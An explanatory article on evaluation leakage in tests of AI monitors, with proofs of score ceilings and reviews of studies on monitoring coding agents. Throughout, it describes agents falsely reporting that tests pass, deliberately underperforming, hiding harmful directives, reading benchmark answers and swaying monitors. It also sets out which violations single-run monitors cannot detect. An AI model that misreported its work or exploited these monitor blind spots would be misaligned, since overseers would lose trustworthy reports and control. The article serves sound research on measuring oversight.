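# Evaluation leakage in tests of AI monitors: how ground truth gets into the score and how to keep it out

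## What a monitor test measures and what counts as leakage

An AI monitor is a program, often itself a language model, that reads evidence about an AI system's behaviour and flags suspected violations, such as a coding agent's false report about its own work. Testers measure how well it does this by running it on cases where they already know what happened. Evaluation leakage occurs when some of that information, which isn't available in deployment, reaches the monitor during the test. The score then comes out too high, and people who rely on it will expect the monitor to catch more than it can.

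Data miners described leakage in predictive models well before anyone tested a language model as a monitor. Monitors are especially prone to it because they read long free text, where an answer can go unnoticed, and because the same person often writes the test cases, labels them and adjusts the monitor.

### What a monitor reads

AI companies already run monitors on their own agents. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes one that OpenAI built on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model. The monitor reviews coding agents' sessions after they end, including their tool use and internal reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers.

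Other monitors read less, or read something else. The usual evidence is the agent's messages, the commands it runs, its reasoning text (the chain of thought a model writes before it answers) and its internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes between input and output). *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests two kinds of detector, activation probes and text monitors, on agents that may give away a secret. Both must give their score before the agent produces its next output.

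A monitor's performance can depend heavily on which evidence it reads. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or all messages, and the monitors that read only the actions do much worse. In several examples, the model's final answer had become shorter and no longer explained how a cue in the prompt had shaped it, but the reasoning still did so explicitly. The paper presents these examples as illustrations, not as a representative sample.

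A score applies to a monitor only with a particular set of inputs, so the tester has to choose those inputs first. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) specifies that the monitor receives the reasoning and some context about the task, and must predict a property of the model's output without seeing the final answer. If the monitor had the answer, it could read the property directly from it.

### An invented example

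Suppose a coding agent ends every job with the message "all tests pass", even though the tests sometimes fail. The monitor sees the agent's messages and commands but not the test results. The hidden state is the fact that determines whether a violation occurred and that the deployed monitor cannot observe. In this example, it is whether the tests passed.

The tester writes 40 transcripts by hand. Twenty end in a true report (the clean cases) and twenty end in a false report (the violating cases). The tester labels each transcript as clean or violating. The monitor flags 19 of the false reports and 1 of the true ones, which gives it a score of 95%. That score will fall to 60% as the tester removes the leaks.

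### Labels and measures

A monitor cannot be scored without labels, because its output alone does not show whether its flags are correct. A monitor that flags 20 of 40 transcripts may have found every false report or none of them.

A label is a record of the hidden state, and it can be wrong. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* labels calls by exact string match. If the secret appears in the output of an agent's call, the call counts as a leak. (Here "leak" means the violation itself, not evaluation leakage.) The rule needs no human judgement, but in two episodes it counted a violation when the agent had only written the secret back into the protected file, which the agent's instructions allowed.

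Many violations can't be found by string matching. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that testing a deception detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks them. Labeling a statement as strategic deception means making a claim about what the model believes and wants. The invented example is far easier to label, because anyone with the code can rerun the tests.

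Once the labels exist, the basic measures are simple. The true-positive rate is the share of violating cases that the monitor flags, here 19/20, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags, here 1/20, or 5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violating cases flagged and the share of clean cases passed:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (19/20 + 19/20) = 95%

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, whatever the mix of cases. For plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, the baseline depends on the mix. If 2 sessions in 100 contain a violation, a monitor that never flags anything is right 98% of the time. But it catches none of the violations and correctly passes all the other sessions, so its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0 + 1), or 50%, the same as guessing.

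Some papers instead report a geometric mean, the square root of the product of the same two shares. *The First Few Tokens Matter* does this for some of its tests. On the invented test the geometric mean is again 95%, but a monitor that flags nothing scores 0, so the two kinds of score should not go in the same table column.

Many monitors output a suspicion score, and the tester picks a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen violating case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two violating cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean cases score 0.6 and 0.2. The violating case has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 0.75. Here too, guessing gives 0.5.

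Total-variation distance describes the evidence a monitor receives, not the monitor itself. It measures how far two probability distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1, and it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible outcomes. Suppose 20% of clean sessions and 50% of violating sessions contain a network request, and the monitor receives no information except whether a session contains one. The distance is then ½ × (|0.2 − 0.5| + |0.8 − 0.5|) = 0.3. The distance is 0 when the evidence has the same distribution in both kinds of session and 1 when the two kinds never produce the same evidence. It also sets an upper limit on the balanced accuracy that any monitor can reach from that evidence.

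### Two uses of ground truth

A monitor test has leakage if the ground truth helps produce the monitor's verdict. Every monitor test contains ground truth, and using it to score a finished verdict is legitimate.

In *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration*, Grynets, Fedorchuk and Lyashkevych (2026) report a leak in their own test of language models as judges. Each judge read some database code and an AI-generated description of it, and had to flag defects in the description. In the original data, each record's identifier encoded its label. Clean records had a marker for "clean" in their identifiers, and defective ones had the exact category of the defect. A judge that received the identifier could have scored well without reading the code. The researchers replaced the identifiers with codes computed from the permitted inputs,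 stopped sending any identifier to the judge, and used the labels only for scoring.

*AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for privacy violations among cooperating AI agents, takes a similar precaution against what it calls "evaluation leakage". Its judges get a segment of the record and a masked scenario identifier, and the private values never go back into their prompts.

The distinction has a compact formal statement. Write x for what the deployed monitor observes, y for the label and M for the monitor. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, defines a monitor of this kind as any function, possibly a randomised one, that takes one transcript and returns "approve" or "block". In deployment, then, the monitor computes M(x). A leaky test scores M(x, z) instead, where z is something extra that carries information about y: even for someone who already knows x, learning z changes the probability that the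 case is a violation. The damage is the difference

inflation = score of M(x, z) − score of M(x)

The tester reports the first term, and readers take it for the second.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) uses a related subtraction to define the uplift from reading a model's reasoning. Uplift is the accuracy of the best possible monitor with the reasoning minus that of the best possible monitor with only the prompt. Like inflation, it measures the value of an extra input, but it is a legitimate measure because the deployed monitor may have that input, whereas it will lack the one that causes inflation.

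A privileged input, z, is information that the test gives the monitor but that the monitor would lack or have to infer in deployment. *Are We Measuring Anticipation?* (Mohammadi and Rowlands, 2026), a study of systems that predict the next action in a video, gives three conditions for calling an input privileged: the information is not directly available from the system's ordinary inputs at the time; the test takes it from annotation or another source that the claim about the system rules out; and a system without that source would have to estimate it from what it observes. Information that the deployment supplies is not privileged, so the test may supply it too.

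Their main result suggests how large the effect can be. The system predicted the next action correctly 30.3% of the time when its history of past actions came from software that recognised them in the video, and 62.3% of the time when the history came from human annotation. Neither condition gave the system the future or the answer itself. The 32-point gap doesn't predict the size of the effect in monitors, because video prediction differs from monitoring and the researchers trained a separate model for each condition. But it does show that keeping the label out of the input is not enough to prevent leakage.

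### The four routes

Label information can get into a monitor's score by four routes:

- The monitor's input can contain something that the deployed monitor will lack, such as a telling record identifier.
- The wording of the cases can give the answer away, if the person who wrote them made the violating ones longer, vaguer or otherwise different in style.
- The source of the labels can be the same evidence, or even the same model, that the monitor relies on, so that agreement between the two passes for detection.
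- Tuning on the test labels, by trying prompts or thresholds and keeping whichever scores best, fits the monitor to the particular cases in the test.

In the first route, the monitor receives z as an explicit input, as in the formula M(x, z). In the second, x contains z indirectly, through features that real transcripts would not have. In the third, the problem is the label y. If y is just another reading of x, a monitor can match it perfectly and still miss the hidden state. In the fourth, the labels have influenced M before the final run. Checking only the list of inputs therefore rules out only the first route.

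Even careful researchers find surface cues in their tests. These are features of wording or format that predict the label in the test set without bearing on the violation. In one test, the cue was the length of the description. After cleaning up their identifiers, Grynets and colleagues tried a rule that used only this length, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.88, while the three language-model judges reached 0.81, 0.87 and 0.89. Xu found a different kind of cue in hand-written cases where one customer's data turned up in another's session. The value from the wrong customer was the larger or the later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, and two language models asked to check the benchmark had passed all of it.

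The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes a precaution against the fourth route in its test of whether monitors can spot an outside influence on a model's answers. It uses one set of responses to filter the material and then a separate set to estimate the score. Reusing the first set would have favoured cases where chance had exaggerated the influence.

### Two neighbouring problems

People often confuse leakage with contamination, where the answers to a benchmark were in a model's training data. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026), a study of language models and causal graphs, includes an audit that separates the two, prompted by a reviewer's objection. The audit checks whether the model could have recognised a well-known benchmark network and recalled its structure, which would be contamination, and whether the variable descriptions written during preparation gave the structure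 away, which would be leakage. Newly written cases fix contamination, but they will still have leakage if they are made by the same procedure.

The other problem arises when the monitored model notices that it is being tested. Smith and colleagues mention a system that feigns helpfulness in testing and turns against its developers once deployed. This behaviour makes the test transcripts unlike real ones and may well spoil the test. But it gives the monitor no information about the labels, so a tester can close all four routes and still have this problem.

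### Where the idea comes from

The concept of leakage took its present form in data mining. Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, in *Leakage in Data Mining*, first presented in 2011, defined it as the introduction of information about the target of a prediction that the model should not legitimately have. The longer journal version, *Leakage in data mining* (2012), draws on its authors' work in industry and on disputes over public contests. One such contest, the IJCNN 2011 Social Network Challenge, asked contestants to predict links in an anonymised network, and the winning team did so by undoing the anonymisation. As a remedy, the article proposes strictly separating learning from prediction. It also says modellers must state their goal explicitly, because what counts as legitimate depends on what the model is for.

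A decade later, in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews from 17 fields in which leakage had affected 294 papers. They regard this as a lower bound, because most reviewers had read only the papers and not the code. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Kapoor and Narayanan also reworked research on civil war, where complex models had seemed to predict outbreaks much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. That advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors.

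Their taxonomy has eight types of leakage in three groups, and most of it carries over to monitors. Illegitimate features correspond to leakage through the monitor's input, and poor separation of training and test data corresponds to tuning on test labels. The remaining group, test sets that do not represent the cases of interest, covers much of what goes wrong with the wording of cases. The taxonomy has no category for where the labels come from, although the paper remarks elsewhere that the recorded outcome is sometimes a poor proxy for the phenomenon. This gap makes sense for fields where a hospital or an archive supplies the outcome, but it is serious for monitors because their testers often have to produce the labels themselves.

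Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that a modelling contest has an impartial organiser who keeps the test data from the contestants, whereas a scientist usually has all the data from the start. Someone who writes 40 transcripts and then tries a monitor on them also has all the data from the start.

By May 2024, the count had grown to 648 affected papers in 30 fields, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list by the same two researchers. Its entry for computer security, probably the field closest to monitoring, lists pitfalls in 22 of the 30 papers reviewed. Kapoor and Narayanan responded with a 21-question form that researchers use to argue, for each type of leakage, that their model is free of it. A group of nineteen then produced a broader reporting standard called REFORMS. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist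 for ML-based science* explains it to general readers and compares leakage to giving out the answers before an exam. The first item in *Checklist for reporting ML-based science*, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, is the population or distribution about which a study makes its claim. For a monitor, that means the sessions it will watch in deployment and the evidence it will have about them.

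## Working out the best score the permitted evidence allows

A tester who knows exactly what the deployed monitor will read can, at least in simple cases, work out the best score any monitor could reach from that evidence. A test score far above this limit suggests that something other than the permitted evidence produced it. The first step is to list the monitor's inputs, before anyone writes a test case.

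### Listing the deployment inputs

For each field the tester records what it contains, who produces it and when it reaches the monitor. The list for the invented coding agent is short:

| Field | Who produces it | When the monitor gets it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's messages during the job | The agent | After the job ends |
| The commands the agent runs, in order | The agent | After the job ends |
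| The final message, "all tests pass" | The agent | After the job ends |
| The monitor's instructions | The developers | Before the first job; they never change |

Anything that isn't in the table can't be used in the test either. That rules out the code, the output of the commands and the tester's own notes.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the inputs to a real monitor, which decides whether Claude Code, the company's coding agent, may take an action without asking the user. The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands and other operations that the agent requests). Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, so that the agent can't talk the monitor into approving something, and the tools' output, because attackers can plant instructions there. As a result, the monitor's input sometimes doesn't show where a detail came from. If the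 agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, it may have found the job's number in a query's output or made it up. A test that left query output in the transcript would be testing a monitor with different inputs.

The column for who produces a field may have unexpected entries. For example, when Claude Code delegates part of a job to a second agent, the instruction it writes appears as a user message in the second agent's session. A tester who filled that field with requests from real users would give the monitor better evidence of permission than it will have in deployment.

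When a monitor runs determines how much of the session a test case may contain. Anthropic's monitor judges each action before the action runs. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews a session within 30 minutes of its end, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Its test cases can therefore include whatever happened after a suspicious command.

The choice of fields also determines which violations a monitor can detect. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways an agent can exceed its authority into eight classes, and monitors into nine levels by what they observe. A monitor at the lowest level misses all eight classes. Each further kind of information, such as the user's intent or a running record of what the user has consented to, lets a monitor detect one more class. The best-equipped monitor that watches a single run still misses one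 class. The intermediate counts depend on how the researchers defined their classes and levels, but the gap that remains for single-run monitors does not.

### The ceiling and its proof

Xu gives a limit for any monitor that reads one transcript at a time. Write P₀(x) for the probability that a clean session produces the transcript x, and P₁(x) for the probability that a violating session does. Let M(x) be the probability that the monitor flags x, which allows for monitors that decide partly at random. Adding up over all possible transcripts gives

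true-positive rate − false-positive rate = Σ M(x) × [P₁(x) − P₀(x)]

M(x) must lie between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest when the monitor always flags the transcripts for which P₁(x) is greater than P₀(x) and never flags those for which it is smaller. The sum then consists of all the positive differences. P₀ and P₁ each add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences cancel, and the positive ones make up half the sum of the absolute differences. That is the total-variation distance, TV. The gap between the two rates can therefore never exceed TV. Since balanced accuracy equals ½ plus half that gap,

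balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

A monitor reaches the bound when it flags every transcript that is more probable in violating sessions and passes every one that is more probable in clean sessions. It can either flag or pass transcripts that are equally probable in both. The proof does not depend on how the monitor works, so a more capable model cannot beat the bound. The bound also does not depend on how common violations are in deployment.

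The inequality is much older than AI monitors. Statisticians call one form of it Le Cam's lemma, which states that the false-positive rate plus the share of violating cases missed is at least 1 − TV. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies this form to detectors of machine-written text.

### The ceiling for the invented example

Suppose the only thing in the coding agent's transcripts that bears on whether the tests passed is whether the agent ran them again after its last edit. Suppose also that the tester knows how often the agent does this in deployment.

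| Command to re-run the tests | True reports | False reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appears after the last edit | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Absent | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Unclear | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

TV = ½ × (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.4

ceiling = ½ + ½ × 0.4 = 70%

The best monitor flags a session when the command is absent or unclear. It catches 80% of the false reports but also flags 40% of the true ones, so its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.8 + 0.6), or 70%. A monitor that flags a session only when the command is absent catches fewer false reports and scores 60%. The tester's monitor scored 95%, 25 points above the 70% maximum for the permitted evidence, which points to a leak.

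Chakraborty and colleagues give a general upper limit on AUC of ½ + TV − ½ × TV², which is 0.82 here. The best possible AUC on these transcripts is lower, at 0.72 if ties count as half. It comes from ranking unclear sessions as most suspicious, then those without the command, then those with it. An AUC of 0.80 would therefore satisfy the general limit but still be too high for these transcripts.

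The ceiling rises if the monitor may read several sessions together. Chakraborty and colleagues note that the distance between two sources grows towards 1 as the number of independent samples increases. If the coding agent's last two reports are either both true or both false, the TV for a monitor that reads both sessions is 0.48, and its ceiling is 74%. The input list should therefore state whether the monitor gets one job or an agent's whole history.

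### When a score is above the ceiling

On a small test, a monitor can score above the ceiling by luck. With 20 clean and 20 violating cases drawn at random from the distributions in the table, the best possible monitor would score 80% or more in about one test in 10, and 95% or more in about one in 13,000. So a score of 80% would be weak evidence of a leak and 95% would be strong evidence.

The test set may also have a higher TV than deployment. If the person who wrote the false reports made them vaguer than real ones, the test set's TV exceeds 0.4, and a monitor can score 95% from the transcript alone. Labelling can also raise TV. If the tester labelled a report false whenever the re-run command was missing, no transcript could occur in both classes, so TV would be 1 and the ceiling would be 100%. The tester should therefore compare the score with the ceiling for deployment, not one calculated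 from the test set.

A score above the ceiling may also mean that the tester overlooked some legitimate evidence. Reducing a transcript to a single feature can lower TV but never raise it, so a ceiling computed from the feature may be too low for the full text. The invented example excludes this by assumption. In a real test, someone would have to find out what evidence the monitor used before blaming a leak.

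A score below the ceiling doesn't show that the test is free of leaks. A poor monitor that would score 55% on the permitted evidence might score 65% with a leak, and the higher score would still look plausible.

The main difficulty in practice is that nobody knows TV for real transcripts. Comparing the 20 clean texts directly with the 20 violating ones is useless because no two long transcripts are identical, so the samples never overlap and the estimate is always 1.

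Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, offer another way to estimate the limit, using the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve. They note that a model whose error falls below it may have overfitted to the test set. If c is the probability of a violation given the evidence in a case, the Bayes error is the average, over all cases, of the smaller of c and 1 − c. When half the cases are violating, the highest possible balanced accuracy is 1 minus the Bayes error.

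In the invented example, c is 25% when the command appears, 62.5% when it is absent and 75% when it is unclear. These make up 40%, 40% and 20% of a balanced test, so

Bayes error = 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 30%

which again gives a ceiling of 70%. The method needs no model of the transcripts, only the probabilities. Even if those are exact, the guarantee that Ishida and colleagues prove is loose for small samples: at 95% confidence it allows an error of about 11 points with 40 cases and about 2 points with 1,000.

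Exact probabilities are rarely available. Ishida and colleagues suggest asking many people to label each case and using the share who choose each label. Random noise in those shares makes the estimated Bayes error too low, and so the ceiling too high, but using more labellers per case reduces this bias. For a monitor, the labellers would also have to judge from the permitted evidence alone, and if they all trusted a confident final message too much, adding more of them wouldn't correct the mistake.

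### Violations that may leave no trace in one run

For some violations TV may be 0 or close to it, however much of the transcript the monitor gets. An agent that deliberately underperforms gives a wrong answer to a question it could have answered correctly. Its transcript may be identical to that of an agent that tried and failed. What makes it a violation is that the same agent would have done better if it had no reason to hold back, and that is a fact about a second run which never took place. (If the agent writes its plan into reasoning text that the monitor can read, TV rises above 0.)

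Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a 2-safety hyperproperty, because it takes two runs to demonstrate a breach. *Local Allow, Global Deny* describes a calendar assistant that may reveal when its user is free, but not why they are busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both runs, so either offer is harmless on its own, but together they show that the hidden reason may have influenced the offer.

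Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks each run separately and never raises a false alarm detects none of these violations. Each run complies with the rule on its own, so any flag would be a false alarm. They also examined the published designs of six guardrails for AI agents, without running the code, and found that none of them compares runs.

They then gave ten versions of the calendar case to nine language models, three times each. The models judged the assistant's actions one at a time. Eight of them never blocked anything in the 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked an action in 3, but it also did so in 1 of 30 trials of a harmless control. All nine blocked an obvious violation every time. When the models received both runs together, eight flagged the pair in all 30 trials and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 17. Most of the models therefore failed on single runs because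 of the evidence they were given.

An agent's output can vary by chance, so a difference between two runs doesn't prove that the hidden fact caused it, and the tester may need many runs to establish a pattern. The tester must also decide which differences count. When Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this behaviour, their first analysis found a statistically significant covert signal, but the model had offered identical slots in both conditions. Their software had been counting a word that happened to differ in the phrasing.

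The ceiling extends this all-or-nothing result to the cases in between. A transcript that is consistent with innocence may still be more common among violating agents, and a monitor that accepts some false alarms can then do better than guessing. It can't when the TV is 0, because the proof above shows that its true-positive rate equals its false-positive rate. To catch 30% of violations, it would also have to flag 30% of clean sessions. A tester who sees a high score on single transcripts for a violation with a TV of 0 has good reason to look for a leak.

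### Where the missing points go

Most monitors fall short of a perfect score for more than one reason. Xu divides the shortfall into three terms:

- The irreducible term is the distance from 100% down to the ceiling. Only different evidence can reduce it.
- The knowledge term is the distance from the ceiling down to the best score available to a monitor with only general knowledge, which doesn't know how clean and violating transcripts differ in this particular deployment.
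- The utilisation term is what remains, the points that a monitor loses by failing to use what it has and knows.

A monitor that scores 60% on the invented example is 40 points short of perfect, and 30 of those points are irreducible. Suppose it loses the other 10 because it flags sessions without the re-run command but passes the unclear ones. If it couldn't have worked out from its general knowledge that unclear commands are a bad sign for this agent, the 10 points belong to the knowledge term. If it could have but didn't, they belong to utilisation. The distinction affects what the developers should do next, because examples from the deployment would help with missing knowledge, while clearer instructions might be enough for poor utilisation.

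*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* divides the shortfall differently, for monitors that read a model's reasoning and must predict some property of its output. The "information gap" measures how badly the monitor predicts the output from the reasoning. The "elicitation error" measures how badly the monitor would recognise the property even if it could see the output. The researchers expect elicitation error to dominate for current models, which have little ability to hide information in their reasoning. If a model did hide information in its reasoning, using the same model as the monitor would remove the information gap.

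The two schemes partly overlap. Both treat not knowing how an agent's reasoning relates to its actions as a lack of knowledge, but elicitation error also covers a vague definition of the property, for which Xu's scheme has no separate term. Xu's three terms add up exactly to the shortfall, whereas the two errors only give an upper limit on how far a monitor can fall below the best one. Because the information-theoretic account assumes that the prompt and the output determine the property, it doesn't cover violations that only a second run could reveal.

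A monitor that uses evidence poorly can do worse when it gets more of it. Extra evidence never lowers the best achievable score, because an ideal monitor could ignore it. But when Anthropic also let its monitor read the agent's prose and the tool output, the monitor performed worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less room to influence the verdict with its own framing. So testers can't assume a field is harmless just because a good monitor would ignore it.

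### Xu's results at known levels of TV

Measuring these terms requires cases where TV is known. Xu built such cases for a service that several customers share. When a customer asks for a stored value, the service returns that customer's own value in a clean session and another customer's value in a violating session.

To make TV 0, Xu draws both customers' values from the same pool and tosses a fair coin to decide which value belongs to the customer who is asking. Swapping the two values leaves every probability unchanged, so any given value is as likely to appear in a clean session as in a violating one. The rest of the transcript must not depend on the class either. For longer sessions, Xu checked this with a program, which caught two pieces of filler text that happened to contain values from the pool.

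This exchangeable construction, so called because the two values can be swapped, is a useful control. Without leakage, a monitor can beat 50% on it only by luck, so a score well above 50% means the answer is leaking in somewhere. Hand-written pairs don't guarantee this 50% limit, as Xu's own first test set showed.

All nine language models that Xu tested performed at chance when TV was 0, as they had to. Their average balanced accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% as sessions lengthened from 2 to 64 turns. Xu also got 49.6% in a test for sycophancy, where a model's verdict follows the user's stated opinion. That test used only transcripts in which the verdict agreed with the user, so that honest and sycophantic models produced the same text.

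When Xu let the models answer that they could not verify the session, they gave that answer in only 12.6% of these undecidable cases. Some models approved almost everything, and others blocked most of it. A tester therefore can't rely on the monitor to report that its evidence is inadequate.

Xu then made the leaked values increasingly conspicuous. At a TV of 1, every leaked value was of the wrong type for the requested field, as if a request for a date had returned an email address. A 20-line program that blocks any value outside the field's pool reached the ceiling at every level, so it scored 100% here. The language models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. None of the average shortfall of 39.1 points was irreducible. Missing knowledge can explain little of it, since telling a date from an email address takes no familiarity with the service.

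A second set of cases shows the effect of missing knowledge. TV was again 1, but every leaked value was plausible for its field, so separating the classes required knowing which values went with which class. The 20-line program scored 50% and the language models 49.8%.

To find out how much of the original shortfall came from poor utilisation, Xu added one sentence to the instructions, telling the monitor to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field. Among the seven models tested both ways, the average at a TV of 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. At a TV of 0 it stayed at chance, which is reassuring, because an instruction that helped there would have exposed a leak in the test. Xu leaves the remaining 16.2 points unexplained. (Xu also tried giving monitors the stored true value or a second run, and with a rule for comparing them the scores were far higher.)

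The ceiling holds for any monitor, but the 60.9% depends on the particular models and prompts, and adding one sentence changed it by 25 points. The models on Xu's list include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer systems have since overtaken. Xu detected no link between a model's capability and its shortfall, but with nine models only a large effect would have shown up. The sessions are also synthetic and vary only in how conspicuous the leak is. One replication used transcripts from a real caching bug in server software, but Xu still had to supply the values from the exchangeable construction to know that TV was 0. The experiments don't include deliberate underperformance, which is probably the example that matters most to developers.

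## Finding, removing and measuring privileged inputs

A tester can list the deployed monitor's inputs and compare them, field by field, with what the monitor receives in the test. Test software often records more than deployment software does, and some of the extra data reveals the hidden state.

In the invented example, the tester copied the layout of the 40 transcripts from the build system's logs, so each transcript ends in a footer with the exit code of the last test run. An exit code is a number a program returns when it finishes, and here 0 means the tests passed. The deployed monitor doesn't get the footer, but a monitor in the test can read the hidden state from it instead of having to infer that state from the rest of the transcript.

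### Where the hidden state enters

The exit code is one of several places to look:

| Part of the input | What it might reveal in a test of a coding-agent monitor |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The instruction to lie that the tester used to produce the violating cases |
| File names | A folder called "false_reports" in the path of a transcript |
| Exit codes | Whether the tests passed |
| Scorer output | The test software's own verdict, written to the same log |
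| Later events | A bug report that arrived after the monitor's decision was due |
| Annotated boundaries | The place where the violation happens, if the tester cut the transcript there |

When testers produce violations by using the system prompt to tell a model to misbehave, a monitor that receives the whole transcript can read that instruction. Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026) avoid this in *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* by showing the monitor only the model's reasoning. They gave eight reasoning models a hidden directive, either harmless (use metric units) or harmful (put a subtle vulnerability into the code), and told them not to mention their instructions. The monitor returned a suspicion score and its best guess at the directive.

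A correct guess could still be luck or an inference from the conversation's topic, so Shi and colleagues added two controls. Their main result comes from harmful cases in which a keyword search had found no mention of the instructions. In those cases, a separate judge that graded the guesses blind found that the monitor named the directive's specific target 82.1% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the directives, so that each guess was compared with one from another case, the figure was 0.0%, so the guesses were not so vague that they would fit any directive. When they ran the same tasks with no directive, the figure was 11.7%, presumably because some topics suggest an obvious target. Most of the 82.1% must therefore come from the reasoning.

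The 1,520 control traces, which came from runs without a directive, also made it possible to measure the false-positive rate. The main data could not provide this rate because every case in it contained some directive.

However, the system prompts also contained a worked example of how to reason towards the target, which the models may have imitated. If so, their reasoning may reveal more than that of a model that acquired its goal in training. Shi and colleagues list trained concealment as an open question.

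File names are easy to overlook as a source of leaks because people rarely think of them as content. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can build AI agents for businesses. The model under test interviews a simulated customer, and the name of one log file would have revealed that the customer was a simulation. The benchmark therefore gives the model access to its own log files individually instead of opening the folder that holds all the logs. The same precaution applies to monitors, although here it keeps the information from the model under test.

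Later events are the easiest privileged inputs to rule out, because the tester can compare their timestamps with the moment when the monitor must decide. But a record of earlier events can also be privileged, as it was in the video study by Mohammadi and Rowlands.

Annotated boundaries are a subtler privileged input. Even the fairer version of that system, which had to recognise past actions from the video, was given the start and end points that human annotators had marked for each action. Without those marks, its accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.3%, and on two other datasets it fell by 2.8 and 4.0 points. A monitor gets similar help if the tester trims every violating transcript to end just after the suspicious command.

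### Tracing, scanning and reading

To remove privileged inputs, the tester first traces each field to the program or person that wrote it and checks whether the same source will supply it in deployment. If not, the tester removes the field. If the source is the same but had access to the label during the test, the tester has to produce the field again without the label.

Building the input from a list of permitted fields is safer than deleting the forbidden ones, because a field added later stays out by default. Srivastava and colleagues prepare their model's task description this way. They drop the evaluation data and the reference solution. For each resource they keep only the name, type and description, because the location field can contain revealing file paths. A program then searches the result for forbidden markers and aborts the run if it finds one.

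The second step is to scan everything the monitor receives for marker strings. For the coding agent, these would include the words "clean" and "violating", the names of the label files, phrases the scoring software prints, and the text of any planted instruction. If the hidden state is a particular value, such as a password, the scan should search for that value.

A person then has to read the hits. The scan for AppSci-Bench covered the files the model could see, the record of its calls and the event log, across seven tasks. It produced 348 hits, and a human reader found no real leaks among them. Srivastava and colleagues had tuned the scan to flag too much rather than too little. It flagged the phrase "ground truth", for example, which the models used for test cases they had made up.

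A tester who discarded every case with a hit would therefore have thrown away good cases. For each hit, the tester needs to know whether the string would also appear in deployment and whether it depends on the label. Counting hits separately for clean and violating cases helps, because a string that appears equally often in both can't separate them on its own.

Finding no real leaks among the 348 hits also doesn't show that the scan would have caught one. The tester can check this by planting a leak, such as a label in a file path, and running the scan again.

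Marker strings find only the leaks that somebody thought of. Language models can look for others, and *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well they do it. Its scanners read transcripts of AI agents working on benchmarks and flagged those in which the agent had access to the answer. Like the AppSci-Bench scan, these scanners check what the tested agent could see, so they would need new instructions to check a monitor's input.

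Some leaks would have escaped any list of markers. One task in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, told the agent to run three programs and report the labels of two lines in the resulting plot. The agent read the labels in the plotting program's code without running anything. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, some agents found the official fix in the project's version history.

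Judged against human grades, the scanner based on GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the transcripts with such access and correctly passed 84% of the others. The one based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 42% but passed 95%. The published scores imply that about four in ten of the first scanner's flags were right, and about six in ten of the second's. Both flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench, where agents are supposed to look for information they shouldn't have. The graders could see the scanners' output while they graded, which may have inflated the agreement.

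This kind of scanner is a useful second pass, but it misses too much to certify a test, and it can't detect a flaw that leaves no trace in the transcript. Mohl and colleagues recommend that people verify its flags.

### Running the monitor with the content blanked

For the last check, the tester doesn't have to guess what a leak looks like. The tester replaces the content of every case with the same placeholder text, leaves everything else in place and runs the monitor again. For the coding agent, this would mean replacing the messages and commands but keeping the instructions, file names, headers and footers.

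If the messages are removed and the remaining input is identical in all 40 cases, a deterministic monitor gives the same verdict every time, and its balanced accuracy is exactly 50%. A score well above 50% means that the remaining input contains information about the labels. If the footer is left in, for example, the monitor could still separate false reports from true ones with no messages to read.

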